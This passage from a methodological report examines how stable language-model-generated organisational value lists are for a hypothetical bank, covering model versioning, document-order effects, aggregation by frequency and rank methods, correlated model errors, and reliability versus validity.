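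After a model is withdrawn, the bank can still read its saved list, but it can't test whether another run would have produced the same one. A newer model may not be a good substitute. Lau and colleagues scored how closely each model's ratings resembled the human profile. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 all scored between 0.29 and 0.30, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.58. Models with similar scores could still have different ratings, because each score combines six themes into one number. Yamani and colleagues conclude that neither size, family nor order of release is enough to predict a model's values.

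It is safest to compare the old and new models while both are available. With 20 lists from each, the bank can calculate a penalty like the one in the study of search products. If the average Jaccard index is 0.62 for pairs of lists from the old model, 0.58 for pairs from the new one and 0.45 for pairs with one list from each, the penalty for changing models is 0.15, which is the mean of the first two figures minus the third.

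If the old model is no longer available, its saved lists can be used in this comparison, but one list isn't enough. If that list has an average agreement of 0.45 with 20 new ones, the models may differ, or the saved list may have been unusual even for the old model. With a single list, the bank can't measure how much the old model's lists varied.

If a model is open-weight, meaning its files can be downloaded, an organisation can keep a copy and run it after the developer withdraws the model. Different hardware or software can still change the output.

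### What to record

The bank should save enough information for someone else to repeat the request, and enough output for them to reanalyse if the request can no longer be repeated.

| Item | What to save |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The provider, the exact version name, and whether the request went through a website or a programming interface |
| Date | The date and time of every run |
| Settings | The actual values of temperature, top-p, seed, length limit and any reasoning setting |
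| Input | The full request, any system prompt, and the attached documents in their original order |
| Output | The complete text of every run, including refusals and errors |
| Later steps | The matching rule, any program or model used to merge values, and any edits by hand |

A product name often does not identify the exact version of a model. Jiang and colleagues list one of their models as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a dated version, while Schaeffer and colleagues used undated names such as gpt-4o. A provider can release a new version under an undated name, so the date of the run is especially important when a paper uses one.

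Settings need similar care. Yamani and colleagues report the temperature but describe the other settings only as defaults. Clifford and colleagues also report the maximum output length, but they too left the remaining settings at defaults, which a provider could later change. The same settings may not suit every provider. Schaeffer and colleagues set both temperature and top-p, which discards the least probable pieces of text, for the OpenAI and Google models. They set only the temperature for Anthropic's models because the company advises against using both.

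The complete output is the most important item to keep, because it can't be recovered once the model is gone. If the bank saves only the names of the final five values, nobody can later check whether the model defined Transparency as openness with customers or as monitoring of employees. With the full text of 20 runs, a researcher could apply a different matching rule, count how often each value appeared, and compare the results with a newer model's.

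## Changing the order of the source documents

When a bank asks a language model for a list of values, it may attach its code of conduct, its policies and a file of staff comments. Often nobody chooses the order of these documents, and it follows the file names or the sequence of uploads. Reordering the documents does not change the information they contain, so if it changes the list, part of the list depends on how the files happened to be arranged.

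No available study shuffles an organisation's documents and compares the resulting value lists. The closest evidence comes from summaries of news articles, summaries of public comments, and short factual answers.

### Why order can matter

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence. In most models, the internal representation of each piece of text can draw only on earlier text. If the code of conduct comes first, the model processes the staff comments in light of the code but processes the code without the comments. Swapping the documents reverses this.

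Models also give uneven weight to different positions. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how the start of a prompt attracts too much attention, while common methods of encoding position favour recent text. Together, these tendencies can cause models to give too little weight to the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". When two values are nearly tied, a small shift in weight can change which one comes first in the list.

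### Three news articles in six orders

For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 120 articles about abortion from six American news outlets and divided them into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received each set in all six possible orders and wrote an overview of 150 to 220 words, with instructions to represent all sides fairly.

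Ma compared every summary with each of its three source articles. The main measure, BERTScore, matches each piece of text in the summary with the most similar piece in the article. It uses vectors that reflect context, so it can detect paraphrases. The table shows how much the average score changed with the article's position.

| Article | First minus second | First minus third | Second minus third |
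| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| Against | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 |

All the differences involving first place were statistically significant, but none of those between second and third place were. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores, a consistent but modest effect.

Two other measures, ROUGE-L and SummaC, showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. ROUGE-L counts the words that the summary and the article share in the same order, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the summary's claims. For articles in favour of abortion rights, the ROUGE-L result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055), so a small effect on wording remains possible. Ma suggests that Gemini adopts the vocabulary and line of argument of the first article without copying its sentences. That fits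 the results, but the study did not measure framing separately to confirm it.

Ma appears to have run each order only once. With three positions and *N* summaries, the share of variation that position explains is

η² = 2*F* / (2*F* + *N* − 3),

where *F* is the test statistic. For articles in favour, *F* = 9.25 and η² = 0.072, so *N* is about 241. Forty sets in six orders make 240 summaries, which leaves no room for repeats.

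The average advantage for the first article is pooled over 40 sets, so it doesn't depend on repeats. But without repeats, the study can't separate the effect of order on any one set from ordinary sampling variation.

### Hundreds of short comments

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found no such advantage in much longer lists of texts. They collected 1,000 comments on each of two questions, one about American tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B-a3b summarised the first 500 comments on each question and, separately, all 1,000. A smaller model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each comment. The researchers averaged the scores in blocks of 20 neighbouring comments and found no consistent rise or fall along the list. (The paper's introduction still names sensitivity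 to input order as a finding, which this analysis doesn't support.)

The analysis could easily have missed an effect like Ma's. If only the first comment gained 0.04, the average for its block would rise by 0.002. Zhu and colleagues also do not report shuffling the comments for this test, so each position always held the same comment, and a hard-to-summarise comment near the top could have masked an advantage. The scoring model is also imprecise, and its scores have a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings.

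The difference in inputs probably matters more. Each news article made up about a third of the input and was the only one with its stance. Comments repeat one another, so a summary can represent comment 700 well because comment 12 made the same point. A model that relied mostly on early comments could therefore still appear to represent early and late comments equally well. The studies also measured different things, since a summary can use the first article's vocabulary and still represent everyone's opinion. They used different models too, and neither study can show which of these differences explains the results.

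A bank's code of conduct and policies resemble the news articles, because each may be the only source of a particular value. Its staff comments resemble the public comments if they are in mixed order, but sorting them by department could change that. Ma cites Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), who found that sorting tweets by dialect could make summaries favour whichever group came first.

### How a flat average can hide changing lists

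Changing the order of the documents can change individual lists even if no position has an advantage on average. Suppose a model includes Innovation only when the bank's strategy paper comes first, and Prudence only when the risk policy comes last. The list then contains both values when the strategy paper comes before the risk policy, and neither when the order is reversed. An average by position would show no effect, because the first and last documents each contribute their value in half of the cases.

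The same problem limits what a bank can learn from reassuring results on newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and tried that document in five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions, compared with 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. These figures are averages over 500 questions, so they don't show how many individual results changed. If a model answers 400 questions correctly with the key document first and 400 with it in tenth place, the two sets could be identical, or they could share only 300 questions, in which case moving the document changed the result for 200.

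Zhang and colleagues studied individual questions by giving small open models five documents in all 120 possible orders. They set the temperature to 0.01 so that sampling added almost no variation. The internal states for different orders were mixed together in the models' early layers, but in later layers they separated into groups that corresponded to different answers.

The researchers then measured how often reordering led to a wrong answer on 1,000 questions. For Llama 3 8B, the rate was 51% with the key document fixed in first place and 84% with it in last place. It is unclear from the paper's definition whether the rate counts questions or individual orders, or whether it includes questions that the model gets wrong in every order. Under either way of counting, the rise means that order affected at least a third of the questions.

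Average accuracy in the same paper changed far less. One version of the model, trained to use all positions more evenly, lost less than one point of accuracy on this dataset when the researchers shuffled the documents. Reordering still led it to wrong answers at rates between 30% and 73%, depending on where the key document was. The two tests used documents from different search programs, so the comparison is rough.

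These results may overstate the problem for a bank that uses a leading model, since larger models in the study were less sensitive to order. But a value list has no single correct answer, so changing the order may affect a model's list more than its answer to a factual question.

### Splitting and merging

Dividing long documents into parts creates more orderings that could affect the output. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) split Danish interviews into segments of two questions and answers. Longer segments had seemed to give less stable output in early trials, although the researchers didn't test this systematically. A small Mistral model then assigned short labels, called codes, to each segment.

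The model built its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes. It then took the remaining codes one at a time, assigning each to an existing theme or setting it aside. Whenever 20 codes had accumulated, the model looked at another random 12 and could add themes only for patterns the existing ones didn't cover.

Under this procedure, the first batch can affect how all later codes are grouped. If it produces a broad theme such as Family Life, later codes about divorce or childcare may be placed under that theme, whereas a first batch with several codes about divorce might have produced a separate theme for divorce. The finished analysis had fewer and broader themes than the human one, as one would expect if early themes absorbed later codes. But Jeldtoft and Yousef didn't repeat the process with a different starting batch or sequence, so the cause is uncertain.

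Order can change the result even when a simple program with no randomness does the merging. Suppose the program compares each new value with the first member of every existing group. Integrity is close enough to merge with either Honesty or Reliability, but those two are too far apart to merge with each other. If Integrity comes first, the other two join it and the final list has one value. If Honesty comes first, Integrity joins it but Reliability starts a new group, so the list has two.

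### Testing the effect of order

A bank can measure the effect by comparing lists from one fixed order with lists from many shuffled ones.

1. Keep the model, settings and wording the same throughout, and keep the request in the same place, either before or after the documents. Give the documents titles instead of numbers, because a label such as "Document 1" may suggest importance.
2. Run one order 20 times. The average agreement across the 190 possible pairs of lists shows how much sampling alone changes the answer.
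3. Shuffle the documents 20 times and run each new order once. These 190 pairs differ because of both sampling and order.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. If the Jaccard index is 0.62 for the fixed order and 0.50 for the shuffled ones, order accounts for a loss of 0.12.
5. Check whether the difference could be due to chance with the same label-shuffling test as for paraphrases, using the labels "fixed" and "shuffled" on the 40 lists.

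The fixed order may produce unusually stable lists, for instance because its first document strongly suggests one opening value. Repeating step 2 with a second fixed order helps check for this. At temperature 0, step 2 should return nearly identical lists, so almost all the variation in step 3 comes from order. That makes the effect of order easier to see, but doesn't show how large it is compared with the sampling variation at the bank's usual temperature.

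Twenty shuffles can't cover every order, since five documents have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. The test estimates the typical effect of shuffling but provides little information about any particular document. With five documents, the strategy paper would come first in only about four of the 20 runs. To find out whether putting it first makes Innovation more likely, the bank should run equal numbers of requests with the strategy paper first and last, shuffling the other documents each time.

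### Shuffling or separate extraction

Shuffling can also serve as a remedy. If the bank runs the model on many orders and counts how often each value appears, no document benefits from always being first. Each list still depends on its order, so the bank needs a way to combine them. The model also has to reread every document for each run, so 20 runs of a 60,000-word set come to 1.2 million words. An amendment makes little sense before the policy it amends, so the bank should keep the two together, in that order, when it shuffles. If the bank wants its code of conduct to count for more than the staff comments, it should say so in the request, where readers can see it, instead of relying on the code's position.

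An alternative to reordering the documents is to extract values from each one in a separate request and merge the results, so that no document affects extraction from another. One full pass processes about as much text as a single combined prompt, although each document still needs several runs to reveal sampling variation. The order of material within a long document can still matter.

Whether the order effect returns depends on how the results are combined. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a model generated themes for each interview separately, and a second prompt then merged and ranked the themes from 15 interviews. That second prompt again presents its material in some order. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) also began with themes from separate interview excerpts, but grouped them with a clustering program and used the model again only to name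 each group. This avoids one long prompt, but it relies on similarity between vectors to group the themes.

Separate extraction has its own drawbacks. A model given only the sales policy may list Ambition without the conduct rule that limits it. A two-page travel policy may produce a generic list because it contains too little to support a specific one. If every document then counts equally, ten minor policies could push Integrity and Accountability up the ranking because the model tends to list them by default. The bank would have to decide in advance how much each document should count, which a single combined prompt leaves to the model.

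Other remedies are less useful here. Zhang and colleagues retrained models to answer consistently across orders, but their training relied on questions with known correct answers, which value lists don't have. Even after retraining, reordering led to errors at rates of 28% to 73%. Li and colleagues found that position had almost no effect on the average accuracy of models with extended reasoning, and that adding "Let's think step by step" often helped. On English multiple-choice questions, this instruction reduced the gap between the best and worst positions of the correct answer from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points in English, and with the same instruction it was 20.8 points in Chinese. Asking for reasoning is easy to try, but before relying on it, a bank should run the shuffle test with reasoning requested, in the language of its own documents.

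## Combining many lists into one

A bank that repeats its request with several wordings, models and document orders will have dozens of value lists but still need one. Combining the lists reduces the effect of accidental differences between them. If Honesty is missing from one list because of an early word and from another because the strategy paper came first, neither omission will much change how often it appears across a hundred lists.

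But combining can't remove an error that all the lists share. If *s*² is the variance of the shared error and *e*² the variance of the part that differs independently from list to list, the average over *n* lists has an error variance of

*s*² + *e*²/*n*.

Adding more lists reduces random variation in the combined result, but not biases that the models share. If every model tends to add Innovation to any company's list, a thousand more runs will tend to add it too.

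### Dividing up the variation

A crossed design tests every model with every prompt wording and every document order. Three models, five wordings, four orders and two runs of each combination make 120 lists. All the models receive the same wordings and orders, so a difference between models can't come from one having had a clearer prompt.

The analysis takes one value at a time and scores each list 1 if it includes the value and 0 if it doesn't. It then treats each score as a sum:

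score = overall frequency + model effect + wording effect + order effect + interactions + run-to-run noise.

The total variance in whether a value appears in a list is the sum of the variances from models, wordings, orders, interactions and noise. An interaction is an effect that depends on a combination, such as a wording that suppresses Honesty in only one model. For a yes-or-no score, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of lists that include the value. If Honesty appears in 60% of lists, the total is 0.24. If 0.06 of this comes from models, 0.024 from wordings, 0.012 from orders and 0.144 from noise, with no interactions, the shares are 25%, 10%, 5% and 60%. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses the same kind of split for correct and incorrect answers.

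Estimating these shares requires a correction for noise. Suppose three models include Privacy in 90%, 60% and 30% of their lists, which gives a variance of 0.09. If each model wrote 20 lists, noise alone would contribute about 0.009, so nearly all of the variance would reflect real differences between the models. With two lists per model, noise would contribute about 0.09, and the models might not differ at all. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) warns against treating such averages as exact and recommends a mixed-effects model, which estimates all the components together and pulls poorly measured averages towards the overall mean.

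With the components in hand, the bank can extend the formula for paraphrases to predict how precise another design would be. For *M* models, *W* wordings, *D* orders and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the overall frequency is

σ²_model/*M* + σ²_wording/*W* + σ²_order/*D* + σ²_noise/(*MWDR*).

For the Honesty example, this gives:

| Models | Wordings | Orders | Runs of each | Total lists | Standard error |
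| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 31 points |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 60 | 17 points |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 120 | 17 points |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 60 | 15 points |

Spreading 60 requests over different conditions nearly halves the error, while doubling the runs of each combination barely changes it. A second run is still useful in a pilot because it separates noise from interactions.

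Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern when three language models judged whether chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and its interactions with the item and the prompt accounted for another 29%. The prompt's wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three prompts and three judges, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

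Someone building a bank can't reuse these shares of variance, because they depend on the task and even on the outcome measured. In the plastic-bottle study, Haase and colleagues found that prompts explained little of the variance in the number of ideas but 36% of the variance in originality, nearly as much as the choice of model (41%). The shares for the length of a value list and for whether it includes Honesty could differ just as much.

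The formula also treats the models as a sample from a larger population, which is questionable when someone chose them deliberately. If the bank cares only about its three models, the first term drops out and the error in the second row of the table falls to 10 points. Messing therefore treats models as fixed choices. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, calls the variation between models systematic rather than random. It adds changes over time as another source of variation, and these changes can look like noise in data from a single period.

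### Selecting values by frequency

The simplest way to combine lists is to count how many include each value and keep those above a threshold. Suppose Honesty appears in 12 of 20 lists and the rule is to keep any value that the model would include at least half the time. The observed frequency is 60%, but the Wilson interval gives the range of true frequencies compatible with it:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

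with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%. The rule can't settle whether Honesty belongs on the list, since the true frequency could be on either side of 50%. With 20 lists, a value needs at least 15 appearances for the whole interval to lie above 50%, and at most five for it to lie below. Even 60 appearances in 100 lists only just clear the threshold, with a lower limit of 50.2%.

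This interval is valid only if the lists are independent. If the 20 lists come from five wordings with four runs each, and lists from the same wording have a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 12.5 independent lists. The interval then widens to between 34% and 82%.

With a threshold, a small difference in frequency can also decide whether an item is kept or dropped. The interview-theme study kept themes that appeared in at least three of six runs, a rule that a theme with a true frequency of 50% would pass 66% of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest at least two of six for exploratory work, which the same theme would pass 89% of the time, and at least four of six where the stakes are high, which it would pass 34% of the time.

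Counting each value separately can also produce a list that makes little sense as a whole. Suppose 45% of the lists include Honesty, another 45% include Integrity, and none include both. A 50% threshold excludes both values, although 90% of the lists include one or the other. If the matching rule merges the two, the combined value appears in 90% of the lists and passes the threshold. The bank should check for pairs of values that rarely appear together before it applies a threshold.

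### Combining rankings

Two common methods for combining ranked lists are Borda count and Kemeny's rule. Borda count gives each value points for its position in each list, then ranks the values by their total points. With three values, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

Of all possible rankings, Kemeny's rule chooses the one with the fewest disagreements in total with the original lists. A disagreement is a pair of values that the ranking and one of the lists put in opposite orders.

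The two methods can pick different winners. Suppose 20 lists rank the bank's top three values as follows:

| Number of lists | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Integrity | Accountability | Respect |
| 8 | Accountability | Respect | Integrity |

Under Borda count, Integrity gets 12 × 2 = 24 points, Accountability gets 12 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 28, and Respect gets 8, so Accountability wins. Under Kemeny's rule, the order Integrity, Accountability, Respect has 16 disagreements, because each of the eight other lists reverses two of its pairs. Putting Accountability ahead of Integrity raises the total to 20, so Integrity wins.

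Borda count lowers Integrity's score because eight lists rank it last, while Kemeny's rule gives more weight to the majority that prefers Integrity to Accountability. Neither rule is wrong, but the bank should choose one before it sees the result. Removing Respect, or merging it with another value as a synonym, would also change the Borda winner to Integrity, which beats Accountability by 12 lists to 8 when only those two remain.

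The top-ranked value also depends on chance. If the model's true split is 60% to 40%, a quarter of fresh sets of 20 lists would have at least 14 of the first kind, and Borda count would put Integrity first in those sets. Kemeny's rule would put Accountability first in about 13% of sets and produce a tie in another 12%.

Real lists also leave values out. Suppose Prudence appears in only five of 20 lists but comes first in all five. It beats every other value if the comparison ignores lists without it, but loses to most of them if a missing value counts as last. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) notes that Kemeny's method can work with partial rankings, but that doesn't settle what a missing value means. It is clearer to select the values by frequency first and then rank only those.

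*Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) points out that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute when there are many items and hard for outsiders to audit. A manager can check a Borda count with a spreadsheet, which is a good reason to prefer it for a list that other people have to accept.

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on values. Four open models ranked the ten values in Schwartz's theory to identify the top three in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China, and six experts supplied the reference answers. Combining three models at a time by Borda count raised the Jaccard index with the experts' answers by 7 percentage points over the average single model, and rank-biased overlap (RBO) by 11. Majority vote raised both scores about as much, and Kemeny's rule raised them somewhat less.

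Part of the gain arises because one of the four models was very weak, which lowered the average. Adding the Borda gains to the average scores gives a Jaccard index of about 42% for the combinations, slightly below the 44% of the best single model, Qwen3. For RBO, the combinations score higher, at about 41% against 37%. So combining mainly improved the order of the items, and the best single model would have done at least as well at choosing which items to include. A bank usually can't tell which model is best, though, because it has no expert answers to check against.

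In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled the items in sorting and search tasks and combined the resulting rankings by Kemeny's rule. Combining five rankings gave, on average, 67% of the improvement from combining twenty. They also proved that the method recovers the true order given enough rankings, but the proof assumes that mistakes are random, apart from some pairs that are always ranked correctly. A bias that pushes every ranking the same way breaks that assumption.

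### Values that have not appeared yet

Twenty lists won't contain every value that a model could write for the bank. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species from a sample. Items that have appeared only once or twice are the best evidence about those that haven't appeared. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted applied this idea to the words in Shakespeare's known works. If many values are in just one list, there are probably others that aren't in any of the lists.

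The Chao1 estimator uses the number of values seen once, *f*₁, and the number seen twice, *f*₂:

estimated total = observed values + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

Suppose 20 lists of eight values contain 30 distinct values, of which eight appear in only one list (*f*₁ = 8) and four appear in exactly two (*f*₂ = 4). The estimated total is 30 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 38, so about eight values have yet to appear. A variant that corrects for small counts, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/(2(*f*₂ + 1)), gives 5.6 unseen values.

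Each of those missing values is rare. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage, which *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) discusses for repeated model answers, is 1 − *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. Here it is 1 − 8/160 = 95%. About one mention in 20 would be a new value, so the next list of eight would contain 0.4 new values on average.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

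- **The matching is right.** If two of the eight values seen once are synonyms, merging them leaves six seen once and five seen twice. The estimated number still to appear falls from eight to 3.6.
- **The lists are independent draws under the same conditions.** At temperature 0, twenty identical lists have no value that appears only once, and the formula suggests that nothing is missing. Lists from different models should have separate estimates.
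- **Each observation is a separate draw.** A list seldom repeats a value, so the eight values in it aren't independent. The version for lists, Chao2, multiplies the added term by (*n* − 1)/*n*, which lowers it from 8 to 7.6 here.

Chao1 doesn't require knowing how common each value is, but according to *The Rest is Silence* (2025), its result is a lower bound, so more values could be missing than it estimates. It also estimates only what the model might still write under the same conditions, because a value in the bank that the model would never list doesn't affect the counts.

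### Pooling and clustering

PROTECT also combines lists, by pooling and clustering definitions, but it has no frequency threshold. Each cluster becomes one value, whether it contains a single definition from one request or many definitions from all requests. This keeps rare values, but readers of the final list can't distinguish them from common ones.

The number of clusters determines how long the combined list is, as a threshold does in a frequency count. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that an AI system expressed in real conversations, sorts the same pool of values at several levels, with 266, 26 and 5 groups. Liu and colleagues regrouped the 266 with a different clustering method, based on a model's internal activity, and got four categories that only partly resembled the original five.

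People may also draw the boundaries between values differently. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed managers, some respondents wanted to merge Adaptability with Flexibility, and some considered Empathy unnecessary. Following both suggestions would reduce the list from 21 values to 19 without running GPT-4 again.

Accidentally splitting or merging values can affect a working system. One prompt in *VIAS* lists organisational values with their PROTECT definitions and instructs the model to comply with every one, "without exception". Under that prompt, near-duplicates such as Privacy and Confidentiality become separate requirements, and the model is not required to comply with a value lost in a merger.

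The bank can test the effect of these settings by keeping the raw lists fixed and repeating only the combination, with 15, 20 and 25 clusters, with a different program to compute the vectors, and with each source left out in turn. Values that appear in every version don't depend on any one of these settings.

### Where consensus misleads

An inclusion frequency can change with the mix of requests. Suppose one model writes 20 lists and includes Innovation in 14 of them, while another writes five and includes it in one. Pooling the lists gives a frequency of 15/25 = 60%. Giving the two models equal weight gives (70% + 20%)/2 = 45%, so Innovation passes a 50% rule only when the lists are pooled. Messing recalculates the results leaving out each judge in turn, and a bank can do the same with its models and wordings. He cautions that the recommendations still depend on which prompts and judges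 were in the pilot.

A value can also appear often because it is generic, so frequencies need to be compared with the baseline from other organisations' lists here too. Integrity might appear in 95% of lists for any organisation, while Prudence might appear in 20% of the bank's lists and 1% of the others. A 50% rule would keep Integrity and discard Prudence, although Prudence is better evidence that the model used the bank's documents.

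Adding other organisations to the crossed design makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from the organisation, and so to see how common this problem is. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same call transcripts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the calls. The study concerns scores, not value lists, but a similarly low figure for the bank would mean that its lists depended more on the method than on the organisation.

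Shared errors are harder to detect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models made the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4, although each was right more than 90% of the time. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so no number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 could be equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

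Correlations can be even higher in other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, 30 answers from different small models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent answers.

Using models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation within one provider (0.40) as across providers (0.42). The studies used different tasks and measures. Both found more shared errors among more accurate models, so a panel of the best models could be the least varied. Hossain and colleagues' most independent panel mixed leading models with smaller open ones and was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate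 than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%).

According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus works well when errors are weakly correlated, because the wrong answers vary while the right ones match. It fails when the wrong answers match too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

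All these studies had correct answers to check against. For value lists, the equivalent of a shared error is a value that every model adds or omits for reasons unrelated to the organisation. Kostina and colleagues found something close to this when all four of their models assigned the value Security to the interviews much more often than the experts did. Combining the models couldn't remove that tendency. The experts agreed only modestly with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the models' extra Security labels may have been correct, but a vote among the models can't identify which.

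### What to report

Instead of a single list, the bank should report a core, a contested group and the frequencies behind them. With 20 lists from each model, the Wilson limits suggest a simple rule. A value is core if at least 15 lists from every model include it, rare if no more than five from any model do, and contested otherwise. An invented result might be:

| Value | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lists for other organisations | Group |
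| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrity | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 97% | Core |
| Privacy | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 40% | Core |
| Honesty | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 50% | Contested |
| Innovation | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 70% | Contested |
| Prudence | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1% | Rare |

Giving each model its own column shows that Honesty and Innovation are contested for different reasons. All three models give inconsistent results for Honesty, which more runs might settle. The results for Innovation depend on the model, so more runs would only confirm that the models differ. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also recommend this separation for search products.

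The column for other organisations separates Privacy, which is much more common in the bank's lists than in theirs, from Integrity, which appears almost everywhere. The bank shouldn't delete values just because they are rare. Prudence appears in 12 of the 60 lists, far more than its frequency in other organisations' lists would predict, so someone who knows the bank should check it against the documents.

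## Deciding whether a generated list can serve as a target

Managers at a bank can discuss a generated value list as a draft, researchers can report it as a measurement of what the bank's people value, and engineers can use it to train or judge a chatbot. The same amount of instability can be harmless in one use and serious in another.

Differences between runs can be useful when the list is a draft. If Privacy appears in six of ten lists and Prudence in one, managers who see all ten can discuss whether either word describes the bank. If they see only one, they may spend the meeting editing its wording and never consider what it left out.

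*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a similar loss in legal interpretation. Kevin Newsom, an American judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of terms such as "landscaping" and "physically restrained". The paper argues that this method assumes one correct answer, whereas a judge would normally compare several plausible definitions and justify choosing one. A single value list also leaves out alternatives, so the bank should give its managers several lists, including the one that differs most from the rest.

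### Reliability and validity

Anyone who cites a generated list as evidence that "the bank's people value accountability" is using it as a measurement. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, and classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, gives the limit.

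The theory treats each observed score *X* as the sum of a part *T* that stays the same when someone repeats the measurement and a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from the stable part:

*r* = var(*T*) / var(*X*).

Because the error is random, it has no correlation with *T* or with anything outside the measurement. The correlation between *X* and *T* is therefore √*r*, and for any outside standard *Y*,

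corr(*X*, *Y*) = corr(*T*, *Y*) × √*r* ≤ √*r*.

With a reliability of 0.64, the scores can't correlate above 0.80 with any other measure. If the other measure is also noisy, the limit is lower. For a staff survey with a reliability of 0.49, the limit would be √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56.

To apply this to values, a researcher needs numerical scores for many organisations. For example, a model could read the documents of 50 banks and score how important privacy is to each, then repeat the scoring. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates their reliability. In the study of call transcripts described earlier, differences between the calls explained 34.4% of the variation in a score. If the scores for banks were no more reliable, their correlation with an outside standard couldn't exceed 0.59.

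Averaging repeated scores raises the limit on validity. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* scores has a reliability of *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), so averaging four runs would raise a reliability of 0.64 to 0.88 and the limit to 0.94.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) can't replace *r* in these formulas because it measures how much two lists overlap, not shares of variance. The bank's two example lists had an RBO of 0.40 at *p* = 0.7 and 0.53 at *p* = 0.9. Taking square roots would give limits of 0.63 and 0.73 for the same pair of lists, depending on the researcher's choice of *p*. A model that wrote the same five values for every bank would have a perfect RBO, even though its lists couldn't distinguish one bank from another. The Jaccard index has the same problem.

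A highly reliable measurement can still be invalid, because the stable part *T* includes every error that repeats. For example, if the code of conduct mentions transparency on each page, every run may list Transparency, even when staff routinely avoid telling customers about fees.

The bank would have to compare the list with independent evidence, and the right evidence depends on what it wants to measure. A staff survey can test a claim about the values staff share, while past decisions can test a claim about the values the bank acts on. Without a definition of values, nobody can say what evidence would show a list to be wrong. Yet Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values, relying heavily on preferences instead.

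### How much people agree

People also disagree about values, so requiring perfect agreement between runs would be unfair. The closest human comparison is in *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021). Two groups of three people separately derived value lists from the same collections of citizens' opinions, one with 59,461 opinions about relaxing Covid-19 restrictions and the other with 3,221 about energy policy.

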